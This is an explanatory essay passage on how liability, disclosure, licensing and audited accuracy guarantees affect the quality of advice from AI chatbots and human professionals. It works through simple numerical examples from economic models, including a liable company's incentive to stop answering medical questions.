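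Now suppose the AI improves and the chance of a mistake falls to 5%. Checking now saves the lawyer only 300 dollars, so she stops, although checking would still prevent an average loss of 1,000 dollars. Her clients then receive more mistakes even though the AI is more accurate. De Chiara and colleagues find that better technology can backfire in this way.

Making the lawyer liable would solve this problem, but the developer would then have no reason to invest in accuracy. De Chiara and colleagues conclude that the professional should be liable only when it is critical that she check the AI's work. Once the technology is accurate enough to use without checking, the developer should be liable instead. A compromise is to make the developer liable only if the professional did check, but a court would then need a way to know whether she had.

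Their model is about professionals, who can check the advice. A lay client usually can't, so leaving her with the loss does little to encourage checking. That strengthens the case for making the developer liable when the public uses a chatbot directly.

### Vaguer answers and more refusals

Liability can also change the advice itself. In Drugov and Troya-Martinez (2018), in *Vague lies and lax standards of proof*, a seller can exaggerate how well a product suits the customer and can also choose how vague to be. An authority surveys *N* customers, compares what each was led to expect with what she got, and fines the seller if

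$$\frac{\text{average exaggeration}}{\text{spread} / \sqrt{N}} > z$$

The spread is the standard deviation of the differences between customers' expectations and results, and it grows as the advice becomes vaguer. The threshold *z* is the standard of proof, which is 1.645 at the usual 5% level.

Suppose the seller exaggerates by 2 points on a 100-point scale and the authority surveys 100 customers. If the advice is clear and the spread is 10 points, the result is 2.0 and the seller is fined. If the advice is vaguer and the spread is 20 points, the result is 1.0 and he is not fined. The authority would then have to survey at least 271 customers to fine him.

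Drugov and Troya-Martinez find that sellers who exaggerate more are also vaguer, and that requiring stronger proof to penalize a seller makes advice both more exaggerated and vaguer. Vagueness has a drawback for the seller, because sensible customers give vague advice less weight. But a client can't assume that an advisor who avoids definite statements is being careful, because he may be avoiding statements that someone could use against him.

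An advisor can avoid liability more simply by refusing to answer. Suppose a free chatbot answers 1,000 medical questions, and 990 of the answers are worth 20 dollars each to the people who asked, while the other 10 cause 1,000 dollars of harm each. The benefits come to 19,800 dollars and the harm to 10,000, so people are better off with the chatbot than with no advice. But if the company earns 10 cents per answer, it makes 100 dollars, and it would owe 10,000 if it were liable for the harm. It will stop answering medical questions or charge at least 10 dollars for each.

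Many users would pay 10 dollars for advice worth 20, and the price would then reflect the harm. Others couldn't afford it, and some of them have no doctor to ask instead. Making companies pay only for defective products, as the EU does, reduces the problem, because a company owes nothing for occasional mistakes if its chatbot is as safe as people can reasonably expect. But companies would still be more likely to be sued for giving a dangerous answer than for failing to give a useful one.

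Companies can also argue that the user was at fault for believing the chatbot. Under the EU directive, a court can reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person's own negligence contributed to the harm. This gives users a reason to be careful, and it seems fair when someone ignores a doctor's explicit warning. But under the directive, manufacturers should also allow for foreseeable human behaviour, including lapses of concentration. It is also foreseeable that people will believe a detailed, confident explanation of a subject they don't understand. The more convincing a company makes its chatbot, the harder it should be to argue that a careful user would not have believed it.

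### Disclosure and licensing

A remedy that works before anyone loses money would avoid many of these problems. The simplest is to let companies publish how accurate their chatbots are. Grossman argues that sellers will do this without a law requiring it, as long as buyers can check the claims afterwards and sellers can't lie. His example is a closed box of apples. If the seller labels the box "at least six", the buyer should conclude it contains exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said so. If there is no label, she should assume the box is empty.

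By the same reasoning, a client should expect the worst from a company that publishes no accuracy figures for tax questions. But this works only if clients understand the figures and notice when they are missing. Zhang and colleagues model a market in which every certificate of reliability is truthful but only some users can interpret one.

Suppose a more reliable chatbot would save the average user 10 dollars a month in mistakes. It costs 3 dollars more to run, and it is slower, which users count as a loss of 2 dollars, so the net gain is 5 dollars per user. But if only 30% of users understand the certificate, users on average think the chatbot is worth only 0.3 × 10 − 2 = 1 dollar more than the less reliable one. That doesn't cover the extra 3 dollars, so no company has a reason to build it.

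Clearer certificates help more users understand them, and in this example the reliable chatbot covers its running costs once more than half do. Liability works even if nobody understands the certificate. If a company had to pay 6 dollars a month towards the unreliable chatbot's mistakes, the reliable one would be 3 dollars cheaper to supply, which more than makes up for its slowness.

A licence sets a minimum standard, so clients don't need to compare advisors themselves. Zhang and colleagues consider minimum standards useful where mistakes are always serious but blunt elsewhere, because they also remove cheap products that are good enough for many purposes. A chatbot that is too unreliable to recommend a dose of medicine may still be fine for suggesting recipes. A human professional can also lose her licence for dishonesty, and a chatbot's licence would need to carry a similar threat for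 the company behind it. The regulator would also have to test each new version, since passing an examination is evidence only about the version that took it.

### Audited track records

An independent auditor can measure a chatbot's accuracy much faster than a client can, by asking it 10,000 questions in a day. If the chatbot answers 95% correctly, the margin of error is about 0.4 percentage points. The auditor can also report separate figures for tax, contracts and medicines. The questions have to be new to the chatbot and similar to those clients ask, and the company must not be able to choose them.

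A company could combine such an audit with a warranty. It could guarantee, for example, that its chatbot correctly answers at least 95% of tax questions of a defined kind, and refund every subscriber if an audit found a lower figure. Grossman describes a similar guarantee for diamonds, which the buyer can return if an independent person finds that they weigh less than the seller stated. Subscribers would not have to prove that a particular answer was wrong or that it caused a loss, which is the hardest part of an ordinary claim. A company with an unreliable chatbot would expect to pay the refunds, so it would have good reason not to offer the guarantee.

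A refund would be far too small to compensate someone who lost her savings, so she would still need an ordinary claim to recover them. An audit also can't show whether the answer she received is among the 5% that are wrong, and it can't cover questions without known answers, such as whether to accept a settlement.
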